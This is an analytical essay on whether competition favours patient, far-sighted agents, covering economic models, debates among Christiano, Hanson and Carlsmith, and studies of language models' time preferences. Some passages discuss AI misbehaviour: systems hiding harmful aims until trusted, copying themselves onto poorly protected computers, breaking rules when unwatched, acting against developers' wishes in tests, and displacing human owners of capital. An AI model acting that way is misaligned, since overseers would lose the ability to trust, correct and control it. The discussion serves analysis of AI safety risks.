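If wealth passes to patient people, their values will shape more and more of what happens, because owners decide how their capital is used. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) extended this reasoning from wealth to influence in general, arguing that people who care about the very long run will come to dominate the future. He welcomed this because he thought most people's wishes for the distant future are benign. The economist Robin Hanson also expects competition to favour long views, but he doubts that it will preserve the values people hold today.

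### Christiano's argument

Christiano was responding to the fear that competition will gradually strip away kindness and leave only ruthless self-interest. His argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to gather resources now, whatever they want to do with them later.
2. Selection therefore favours people who care about the long run, but it does not favour one long-run aim over another.
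3. The distant future will therefore reflect people's long-run preferences, while their short-run preferences lose influence.
4. The long-run preferences that people hold today are mostly benign.

Suppose Ella wants to fill the universe with happy people and Felix wants to fill it with copies of himself. If Ella spends everything on making people happy now, Felix will expand unopposed. She does better if she delays that spending and either accumulates resources as fast as he does or joins with others to stop him. Until she starts spending on happiness, she behaves much as he does.

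Christiano gave three examples of how selection favours patience. Patient investors accumulate wealth. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it. And people who care how their country will be governed in a century will use their political influence to shape that instead of to win victories today. The point about children is doubtful, since biological evolution does not favour the lowest discount rates.

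Christiano admitted that patient values have not come to dominate in the past, and offered two explanations. The first is that animals don't plan far ahead, so the ones that multiply are those with direct urges to eat and breed. Similarly, organisations that value growth for its own sake grow more easily. The second is that people cannot pass on their values accurately. Children form their own, and a foundation has to hire staff whose views gradually pull it back towards those of the general population. Christiano thought both obstacles would weaken if machines could plan far ahead and control the values of their successors. He called the dominance of patience "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future", though he allowed that obstacles to selection might last indefinitely.

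Christiano based the claim that long-run preferences are benign on his own impressions. In his view, people who think about the far future tend to reach judgements that others would praise, and most would rather reflect than lock in hasty opinions. Their views differ, but he could sympathise with very many of them. Even those who care mainly about their own nation or family, he thought, usually accept that others deserve a fair share. He guessed that a world based on a bargain among all these preferences would be perhaps ten times worse, by his own standards, than one based on his values alone, but probably not a thousand times worse.

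Christiano was considering a period of about a thousand years. Over that time, in a fully automated economy, patient owners with a discount rate one percentage point lower than other owners' would go from 1 per cent of all wealth to almost all of it. If they started with only a millionth, they would still own only about 2 per cent.

### Hanson's predictions

In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson makes a similar prediction but starts from the difficulty of planning. Predators and prey plan a few moments ahead during a chase. Farmers learned to plan for a year, and modern organisations can carry out modest plans over a few years, but they fail badly at larger or longer ones. Better planning is an advantage, so if competition lasts long enough, Hanson expects it to produce actors who care about the distant future and know how to plan for it.

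These actors may be organisations rather than people. Humans have poor incentives to plan well over long periods, because a failed five-year plan can ruin a career, while someone can retire comfortably before a fifty-year plan goes wrong. Hanson suggests holding planners to account through markets where people bet on long-run outcomes. If humans still neglected the future, one could release some organisations, such as investment funds that reinvest everything they earn, from close human control and let the best planners among them grow.

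Hanson thinks this would be very good, because he sees neglect of the long run as perhaps the world's biggest problem. He also believes each nation, firm or family would gain by learning to plan further ahead, so nobody has to wait for others to go first. He has reservations about powerful organisations whose preferences differ from those of living humans, but fears the alternative is that everyone will keep neglecting the future.

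Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, is more pessimistic about what the winners will want. Evolution rewards whatever leads to more descendants, but humans pursue that only indirectly, through a mix of habits and desires. A creature that knew it simply wanted more descendants could work out how to get them in any new environment. Hanson expects our descendants, whether biological or artificial, to become like this, and calls it one of the most disturbing predictions he knows. Someone who builds a useful bridge at the expense of their own lineage makes public-spirited people rarer in future generations. The only escape he sees is to stop evolution, which would require a strong world government and, he fears, lead to slow decay.

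Hanson and Christiano agree that agents who plan for the future will come to control it, but disagree about how far those agents can pursue other aims. Christiano thinks an altruist who plans far enough ahead competes as well as anyone, while Hanson thinks the fittest aim is to multiply. *Long Views Are Competitive* adds that a longer horizon leaves less room for other aims. A person who cares only about the next 24 hours can skip work and betray friends, but a person who cares about the next decade cannot. Likewise, a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the year but not several decades.

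### Whether altruists can afford to wait

The disagreement is largely about whether altruists can postpone their spending long enough. In a fully automated economy, if an altruist spends 1 per cent of their fortune each year on helping people, it grows one percentage point a year more slowly than the fortune of an owner who wants only growth and so spends nothing.

An altruist who did not discount the future could keep up, but only by also spending nothing. With a constant return, waiting another year always allows more good to be done later, so the altruist would never start helping. Saving everything makes sense only if accumulation eventually ends.

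Competition between values might end once every galaxy within reach has been claimed. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, credits Carl Shulman with the first argument of this kind, in 2012. Because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach. Altruists could spread as fast as possible until they had claimed the last of these, and only then make them good places to live. Instructions for this later work would add almost nothing to a spacecraft's load. If the instructions slowed the spacecraft by a trillionth, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind over 10 billion light years.

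The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned this optimism in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He argues that "strategy-stealing", Christiano's term for the idea that people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do, may fail against rivals who want growth for its own sake. He compares these rivals to locusts. On reaching a galaxy, they might burn all of it to get to the next one 1 per cent faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else would not do this, and would fall 100 million light years behind over a distance of 10 billion. Rivals who want to use galaxies, even for bad purposes, would gain from an agreement not to burn them, but locusts would not, because they want to burn them.

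The size of this problem depends on whether a settled galaxy is easy to defend, which nobody knows. A commenter on the talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage at about 80 per cent, and concluded that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. Carlsmith mentions other handicaps. Altruists may refuse to lie or cause suffering, may have to protect vulnerable humans, and may stop to reflect while their rivals press on.

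In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) accepts that far-sighted altruists could survive but doubts that they would gain much ground. Companies and rich people with shorter horizons can also be highly strategic, and he does not see what someone who cares about the next million years could do to displace them. The saving models support this doubt. An owner who discounts at 0.1 per cent a year gives almost no weight to anything a million years away, but the wealth of a rival who did not discount at all would grow only 0.1 percentage points a year faster. Saving therefore separates people who care about centuries from people who care about decades, but it hardly separates them from people who care about longer periods.

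Tomasik adds that egoists who expect to live for billions of years would also care about the distant future. He expects altruism to remain a minority value, much as it is among powerful people today.

Even if selection is not neutral between values, it could still favour good ones. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) argues that competition produced kindness and friendship, because groups whose members cooperate defeat individuals who fight alone. It also produced anger at cheats, which keeps cooperation going. Competition also does not always leave a single winner. Plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean but remain diverse, because once one species becomes common, others evolve to counter it. Becker's economy has no such check, because growing richer does not make the most patient household easier to beat.

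These values emerge only under conditions such as repeated dealings, gains from trade and roughly equal power. Patience helps cooperation, because people who value future trade have more to lose by cheating. But if patience also concentrates wealth, it destroys the rough equality that makes the strong cooperate with the weak. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* also warns that immortal AI systems that each had one fixed aim would have less to trade with each other than people do, because people want many things at different times.

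### The cost of keeping values stable

Christiano's planners have to keep the same aims for centuries without falling behind. A commenter on his post pointed out that humans would have to build such planners before competition had changed values much, and give them altruistic aims. The planners would then have to survive alongside rivals that were less far-sighted or whose values drifted.

Christiano agreed that he had not dealt with the transition to machine intelligence. He thought it more likely than not that humans would manage it, but put the chance below 90 per cent. He replied that a rival who cannot reason about the future is weak in the long run, and could win only through an irreversible victory such as killing everyone else. The commenter then argued, more precisely, that the value-stable planners humans can build in time may be too inefficient to survive against other designs.

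Christiano's reply does not work against this version, because the rivals need not be short-sighted. They could reason well about the future but care less about whether their successors share their aims, and so avoid the effort of checking.

Suppose that two funds start with equal capital, earn 10 per cent a year and reinvest everything they don't spend on checking their managers. The careful fund spends a tenth of its income making sure that its managers share the founder's aims, so it grows at 9 per cent. The careless fund skips these checks and grows at 10 per cent, but each year managers with other aims take over 2 per cent of the capital that still serves its founder's aims, and they keep investing it. After 500 years, the careless fund has about 150 times as much capital as the careful fund, but almost none of it serves its founder's aims. The careful founder made the better choice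 by their own standards, but managers with other aims now control nearly all the capital.

If only 0.5 per cent changed hands each year, even the founder would do better with the careless fund, because the capital still serving the original aims would be about 12 times the careful fund's. A planner who cares only about a particular aim may therefore do best to accept some drift.

Digital technology might make checking easier. Assadi notes that AI systems could use error correction to preserve complex values indefinitely, and that people might be able to reset a system whose goals had changed. But error correction protects an exact copy, while competition may require new, more capable designs whose aims are harder to verify. If values keep drifting, selection will keep acting on them, as Hanson expects, and today's long-run preferences will only be a starting point. Drift would also make it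 harder for a harmful aim to last forever.

### Long-run aims that are not benign

Christiano acknowledged that his impressions came mostly from academics and intellectuals. People can also express generous wishes for the distant future without giving anything up, whereas selection favours those who make sacrifices for it, and their aims vary widely. Franklin's funds were meant to benefit the public, but Thellusson's equally patient plan was meant to enrich his own heirs. Religious fanatics, extreme nationalists and political revolutionaries also make large sacrifices for their visions of the future.

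The replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, shows what happens when such groups compete. If xᵢ is a group's share of all influence and fᵢ is the rate at which its influence grows, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄),

where f̄ is the average growth rate of all groups, weighted by their shares. A group gains ground whenever it grows faster than this average.

Suppose that people with benign long-run aims start with 1 per cent of influence, and that theirs grows by 10 per cent a year relative to that of people who care only about the short run. They reach 5 per cent after about 17 years and half after about 48. This is much faster than differences in saving would allow, but ideas can spread by persuasion as well as by wealth. Now add a group of fanatics who start with 0.2 per cent and grow by 12 per cent a year relative to the short-sighted majority:

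| Year | Benign planners | Fanatics | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 25 | 10% | 3% | 87% |
| 50 | 43% | 21% | 36% |
| 100 | 45% | 55% | 0.3% |
| 200 | 12% | 88% | 0% |

The benign planners do well for about 70 years and reach a share of 55 per cent. By then they are competing mainly with the fanatics, who grow faster. Christiano's conclusion therefore requires benign planners to outgrow short-sighted people and, over the long run, to grow at least as fast as every other group that cares about the future.

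Nobody knows whether patient values will govern the future. Fanatical movements can recruit quickly when people are afraid, and they may use violence that others reject. But they also tend to collapse. A movement that repeatedly triples its influence in one generation and loses three-quarters of it in the next shrinks by a quarter every two generations. People willing to compromise may also find more allies.

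### Victories that come before patience pays

Christiano concedes that a short-sighted competitor could win an irreversible victory. This matters because selection through saving is so slow. With a one-point gap in discount rates, a patient group that starts with 1 per cent of wealth needs 460 years to reach half. If there were a 0.5 per cent chance each year that some group seized permanent control, the chance that none did so in that time would be only about 10 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be 63 per cent.

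The group that seized control would not have to care about the distant future. A ruler who wants only to stay in power for life may create institutions that last for centuries. Far-sighted altruists could be slower to act, since they have more reason to fear an irreversible mistake and may be unsure what they would want after further reflection.

Assadi considers an "evolutionary future", in which nobody takes control and competition moves the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The spread of farming is a historical example. Early farmers were less healthy and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they usually won fights over territory, and hunter-gatherers had to take up farming, move away or die.

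According to Assadi, three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a defensive advantage so great that groups can ignore their rivals. If nothing else could prevent it, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these).

If each of these probabilities were 70 per cent, their product would be 34 per cent. Assadi recommends no figures and argues only that dismissing an evolutionary future requires great confidence that at least one of the safeguards will exist.

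A strong defensive advantage would be best for Christiano's planners, because they could compete hard until they were safe from attack and then pursue their other values. Assadi is unsure whether people would give up consumption now for benefits so far in the future. Selection for patience is some reason to think they might, because people willing to wait would by then own more of the world.

The other two safeguards would restrict competition directly, but a world government could become a tyranny, and without rivals it might stagnate. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, at least to stop locust-like values from taking over. People who don't hold those values would have to impose the limits while they still have the power to enforce them.

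## Would the most patient AI systems come to own most?

The theory that the most patient agent ends up owning most capital could fit AI systems better than it fits people. A program has no fixed lifespan, and an exact copy has the same discount rate as the original, whereas a patient person may leave her fortune to an impatient child. But AI systems own nothing yet, and it is hard to tell how patient they are.

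### What tests of language models have found

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested 16 language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each model chose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The researchers varied the later sum and repeated every choice 20 times, swapping the order of the options half the time. They then calculated the yearly interest rate that best fit each model's choices. A model that applied 5 per cent, for example, would wait a year for $107 but not for $103.

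Half of the models are shown here:

| Model | Implied interest rate | Reliability | Rate for a one-month wait | Rate for a five-year wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 0.94 | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.88 | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 12.7% | 6.0% |
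| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 24.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 12.2% | 12.6% |

A reliability of 1 would mean that a single interest rate explained all of a model's choices. The lowest score was 0.75, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer models tended to score higher. The models also understood the task. When told which interest rate the user wanted, all 15 models tested this way chose correctly at least 94 per cent of the time.

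Fish and colleagues ran the test on six models with 36 different names for the user, to see whether small changes in wording mattered. Differences between models explained 97.9 per cent of the variation in the results, and the names had no significant effect. This is a mild test, since a user's name has little bearing on the choice.

Several models demanded a higher annual rate for a one-month wait than for longer ones. This looks like hyperbolic discounting, but Fish and colleagues suggest the models may be allowing for the trouble of waiting. Gemini 3 Pro Preview once took $100 over $105 a month later, partly because $5 would not repay the effort of tracking the payment. If a model treats any wait for $100 as costing $1, it will demand about 12 per cent a year over one month but only 0.2 per cent a year over five years.

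None of these figures measures ρ, because anyone who can borrow and save freely should compare sums of money at the market interest rate, however patient they are. American savers could earn about 4 per cent in 2025, so a model that recommends waiting for any higher return may just be giving sound financial advice.

### How stable the answers are

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a 27-question test that psychologists have used to compare heroin users with other people. The test measures a number k, where a sum D days away is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its face value to the respondent. For ordinary people k is about 0.013, so a sum loses half its value when it is 77 days away. The models' scores were three to eight times lower. The highest, 0.0041, came from a small model told to answer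 as a heroin user. Claude and Gemini both scored 0.0016, so a sum loses half its value when it is 625 days away.

These models are very patient by human standards, but a k of 0.0016 still means they would want 58 per cent interest to wait a year. The Claude models in Fish and colleagues' test accepted between 4 and 10 per cent for the same wait. Measured patience therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask.

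Rios-Sialer and colleagues then raised the later sum in steps, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where a model would switch to waiting. A small Qwen3 model switched on 26 of the 27 questions when it answered directly, but on only 10 when it first wrote out its reasoning. In one case it took $31 today over $620 in a week. When it answered directly, its switching points implied an average k of 0.076, about 30 times its score on the questionnaire. Sometimes the model's written reasoning favored taking the money now, but it then chose to wait.

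The most capable models are probably less erratic. In another test, 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. One small Qwen3 model still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option was listed first. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly in at least 95 per cent of cases.

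Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, also found odd behaviour in a small Qwen3 model, which required less compensation for longer waits. A model twice the size required more, as people do, although it hardly discounted short delays. Across several model families, models that reasoned before answering had more consistent preferences in general.

### Advice and the model's own preference

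Fish and colleagues asked models to choose on someone else's behalf, so their results concern advice, and a model can recommend patience without being patient itself. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 models which option they would prefer themselves, in choices involving about 20 cents and delays of a few weeks.

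Only two models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini, clearly became more willing to wait when told to be future-oriented and less willing when told to be present-oriented. Some of the others gave the same answer every time, and some gave answers that looked random. When told to act as an AI, the two responsive models favoured the future. Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that models that understand time preferences see themselves as future-oriented. Two models are weak evidence, and a model told to act as an AI may be imitating how people write about AI.

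A model gives up nothing when it answers that it would wait for 20 cents. Its patience would show more clearly in how it used resources it controlled. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a budget for a long project, letting unspent money earn interest, and measuring how much it saved without being told to. None of these four studies did this.

### What selection would need

For patience to decide which AI systems become rich, they would have to

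- control capital and reinvest what it earns,
- differ in their discount rates, and keep those differences through copying and retraining,
- decide for themselves how much to save, and
- be reasonably safe from losing their capital.

As of late 2026, no major legal system lets an AI system own property. Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. Companies can own property, but Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be human, and Britain requires at least one to be. The rules for limited liability companies are looser. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that people could set up such a company, leave it without members and let software run it. Software can also hold the key to a cryptocurrency account, which gives it control of the money without legal ownership.

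AI agents already spend other people's money. Companies sell agents that can shop using a customer's accounts, and Fish and colleagues cite a report that JPMorgan Chase plans to use AI to decide how to vote its shares. American law has recognised contracts made through electronic agents since 2000, but such a contract binds the person behind the agent, who also owns whatever the agent buys and any return on it.

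Copying a model preserves its discount rate, but a new version can have a different one. The interest rate implied by the models' choices rose from 5.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and fell from 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.9 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet. If discount rates change with every yearly version, no gap between models lasts long enough to matter much. A six-point gap makes one fortune only about 6 per cent larger than another after a year, and the next versions may reverse the gap.

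For now, owners also decide how much to save. A pension fund that hires an AI manager sets its own rules on payouts, so the fund's growth depends on its own patience. The model's tendencies matter more when instructions are vague, because it may then fall back on them, as Fish and colleagues point out. Suppose two people with equal capital and no wages let their AI agents decide how much to spend. If one agent spends 4 per cent of the capital each year and the other 11 per cent, the first person will be about four times as rich as the second after 20 years, so selection would favour people whose agents are patient.

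An AI system's hold on capital would also be insecure, because its developer can retrain it or shut it down. Google withdrew Gemini 1.5 Pro before Fish and colleagues could run one of their tests on it. If a system expects to control its capital for an average of 18 months, the risk of losing it effectively adds about 67 percentage points to its discount rate. Even a system with a ρ of zero would then spend quickly, unless it expected its successor to use the capital for the same aims.

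### How fast a large gap would work

If AI systems did meet these conditions, large differences in their discount rates could have a rapid effect. The formula for a fully automated economy gives these times for an owner to go from 1 per cent of wealth to half:

| Gap | Example | Years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | An AI system that does not discount and people who discount at 3% | 150 |
| 7.6 points | The most and least patient models in *EconEvals*, if their rates measured ρ | 60 |
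| 50 points | A patient system and systems built to be very impatient | 9 |

The nine-year figure applies only if the impatient systems own nearly all the capital at the start. Even a perfectly patient system gains only a small advantage over human owners each year.

The formula also assumes that AI systems consume, meaning that they spend on their aims without earning a return, for example by buying computing time to prove theorems. A system whose only aim is to make a fund grow would consume nothing and reinvest everything, whatever its ρ. Patience would make no difference among such systems, and those with the highest returns would eventually own the most.

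### Selection by developers and customers

As long as people own AI systems, the ones that spread will be those that developers choose to train further and customers choose to use. A popular model may run as millions of copies while an unpopular one disappears, regardless of how much either would have saved.

This process can be much faster than selection through saving. A model that goes from 1 per cent of the market to half in a year has increased its use 99-fold relative to its rivals. An owner with an advantage of 7.6 points a year would need 60 years to make the same relative gain in capital.

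Developers and customers may often reward quick results. Developers can train a model cheaply on tasks that a computer can grade within minutes. A customer can check a new program today but cannot tell for decades whether a retirement plan was good, and by then the model that wrote it will no longer be in use. Customers may prefer an investment manager who had a better last quarter, even if another would have made them richer in 20 years.

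But some customers need a patient model. An insurer or a pension fund has to plan for decades, and a careless model could ruin it. Mazyaki and colleagues want AI assistants to fit their users' long-term goals, and Fish and colleagues hope that businesses will use tests like theirs to choose models. If customers look for a model that matches their own patience, both patient and impatient models can survive, whereas in Becker's economy even a slightly less patient household eventually loses all its capital.

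Customers could more easily spread acquisitive behaviour. A company wants its agents to make money and not lose it, so it will copy the ones that do this best. Some of those agents may succeed because they break rules when nobody is checking. An agent that acquires money for a company does not necessarily want any for itself, but it has learned the skills it would need to get some.

### Impatience as a safety measure

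If patience helps AI systems gather power, developers might make them safer by building them to be impatient. Suppose a system halves the weight it gives a result for each hour of delay. A prize that arrives in a week would then have to be about 4 × 10⁵⁰ times as large as one available now to be worth as much to it. For such a system, a plan to take over the world that needed months would not be worth starting.

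Impatience could also make a system easier to test. A patient system with harmful aims may behave well until its developers trust it, then act on those aims. An impatient one would take even a small forbidden gain immediately and so reveal its aims.

The main weakness is that an impatient system still accumulates capital if its return exceeds its discount rate. The system with a half-life of one hour would build up resources if it could double them in less than an hour, perhaps by copying itself onto poorly protected computers. Similarly, a system with a ρ of 15 per cent a year would run down its capital at a return of 5 per cent but accumulate more at 20 per cent. A discount rate that seemed safe in today's economy could therefore stop being safe after full automation.

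An impatient system might also begin a long plan if the first step took almost no effort. It would ignore delayed harm, so it might choose a method that worked slightly better now even if it caused a disaster later. If it built another AI system to finish a job quickly, it would have no reason to make that system impatient too.

Hyperbolic discounting is an especially unreliable safeguard. A system that discounts this way can foresee that it will later reverse its plans, so it has a reason to rewrite itself now.

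The rewritten system would become very patient over time. Suppose it used to give a reward D days away a weight of 1/(1 + D). It would keep the weight it gave each date on the day of the change, so t days later its discount rate would be 1/(1 + t) a day. That is about 10 per cent a year after ten years and about 2 per cent after fifty. A system with a constant discount rate has no such reason to rewrite itself, because the relative weight it gives two dates stays the same as they approach.

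A language model's tendencies come from training, so developers cannot simply enter a discount rate. Rios-Sialer and colleagues came closest by steering a small model. They located the layers of the network where its choices between short-term and long-term options formed, and added a fixed pattern of numbers to the activity there. At the best setting, the odds that the model favoured a long-term answer over a short-term one rose about 3.4-fold. Stronger steering made the text worse, and the method did not give the model a discount rate that would hold across situations.

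An impatient system would also be less useful for long projects, so customers might switch to more patient ones. If AI systems ever owned capital, impatient ones would soon own very little. Impatience therefore seems more promising for short experiments than for systems that must compete for years.

### Short tasks and the motive to accumulate

Today's systems may have little reason to accumulate capital even if they are patient, because their tasks are short. Spending five years earning money first might make sense for someone with a thirty-year plan to reform a government, but not for someone organising a party next week.

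If an agent spent two days obtaining extra computing power that let it work 25 per cent faster, it would save time only on jobs that would otherwise take more than ten days. In late 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they usually work much faster than that person. Few of their tasks therefore last long enough for such a large investment to save time.

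This protection will weaken as tasks get longer. Up to 2025, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every seven months. At that pace, models would go from completing a day's work to completing a year's work in less than five years. Companies also want agents that can run whole businesses, and to do that well, an agent must be able to acquire and guard resources.

Short-lived copies of a model could also have a motive to save for one another. If training gives all the copies the same aims, a copy that runs for an hour could leave money or computing power for the next one. The copies would then plan over the life of the model, or even of its successors. This would require aims that last beyond each copy's own task. In tests, some models have knowingly acted against their developers' wishes, but this does not show that they have such lasting aims.

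### AI systems as owners

Trammell and Patel expect the heirs of today's richest and most patient investors to own most of the world after full automation. A commenter on their essay replied that AI systems will own it instead, and credited the argument to an essay by Beren Millidge. On this argument, rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital, so existing owners can keep their share only by continually moving into the right assets. Buying a little of everything won't work, because outsiders can't judge or even find many of the new investments. AI systems will know more about these investments than people do, so the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero.

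Trammell and Patel accept part of this reasoning. They expect much existing property to become less important, since an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or computers. But they treat AI entrepreneurs as a form of capital, which people will own and leave to their heirs. An AI system does not get rich by knowing more if it uses that knowledge for its owner. They also argue that once AI systems make the investments, everyone with the same budget will eventually get equally good advice.

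The reader's conclusion therefore requires some AI systems to keep what they earn. They might start with stolen money, with gifts or with property that a change in the law allowed them to own. If they began with 0.1 per cent of all capital and reinvested as much as human owners did, the time they needed to reach half would depend on how much more they earned:

| Advantage in yearly return | Years to own half |
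| --- | --- |
| 1 point | 690 |
| 5 points | 140 |
| 20 points | 35 |

An AI system that owned itself might earn more than one that had to wait for human approval. But people could give obedient systems the same information and let them act almost as fast. The obedient systems would also start with nearly all the capital and computing power, and could use it to stop the self-owning systems early. If self-owning systems earned one percentage point more per year, people would have centuries to respond, while with a 20-point advantage they might have a few decades.

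People could also remain the legal owners of capital without having much control over it. If owners who overruled their AI managers lost money to those who never did, most would learn not to intervene. They would still receive the income, at least while the law protected them, but the managers would decide how to use the capital.

That protection depends on who controls the state. Trammell and Patel think people could keep democratic power even if nobody needed their labour, because many of them could still cause great destruction, for example with biological weapons. The reader objects that such weapons mainly endanger people and would do little harm to a state run by machines. The threat would also give the state a reason to keep its human population small and under control. The objection is strong, but it does not rule out other ways for people to keep control, such as obedient AI systems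 in the police and the army.

Patience has only a small role in this argument. AI systems would displace human owners because they knew more and earned higher returns, and an impatient system could do that too. Once AI systems owned most of the capital, selection for patience could begin among them. Trammell and Patel note that AI systems may find it much easier than people to commit themselves to a policy, so a patient system might be able to bind its successors to keep saving. But a system whose discount rate was one percentage point lower than the others' would still need centuries to become much richer than they were, and a rival whose rate of return was two points higher could overtake it.
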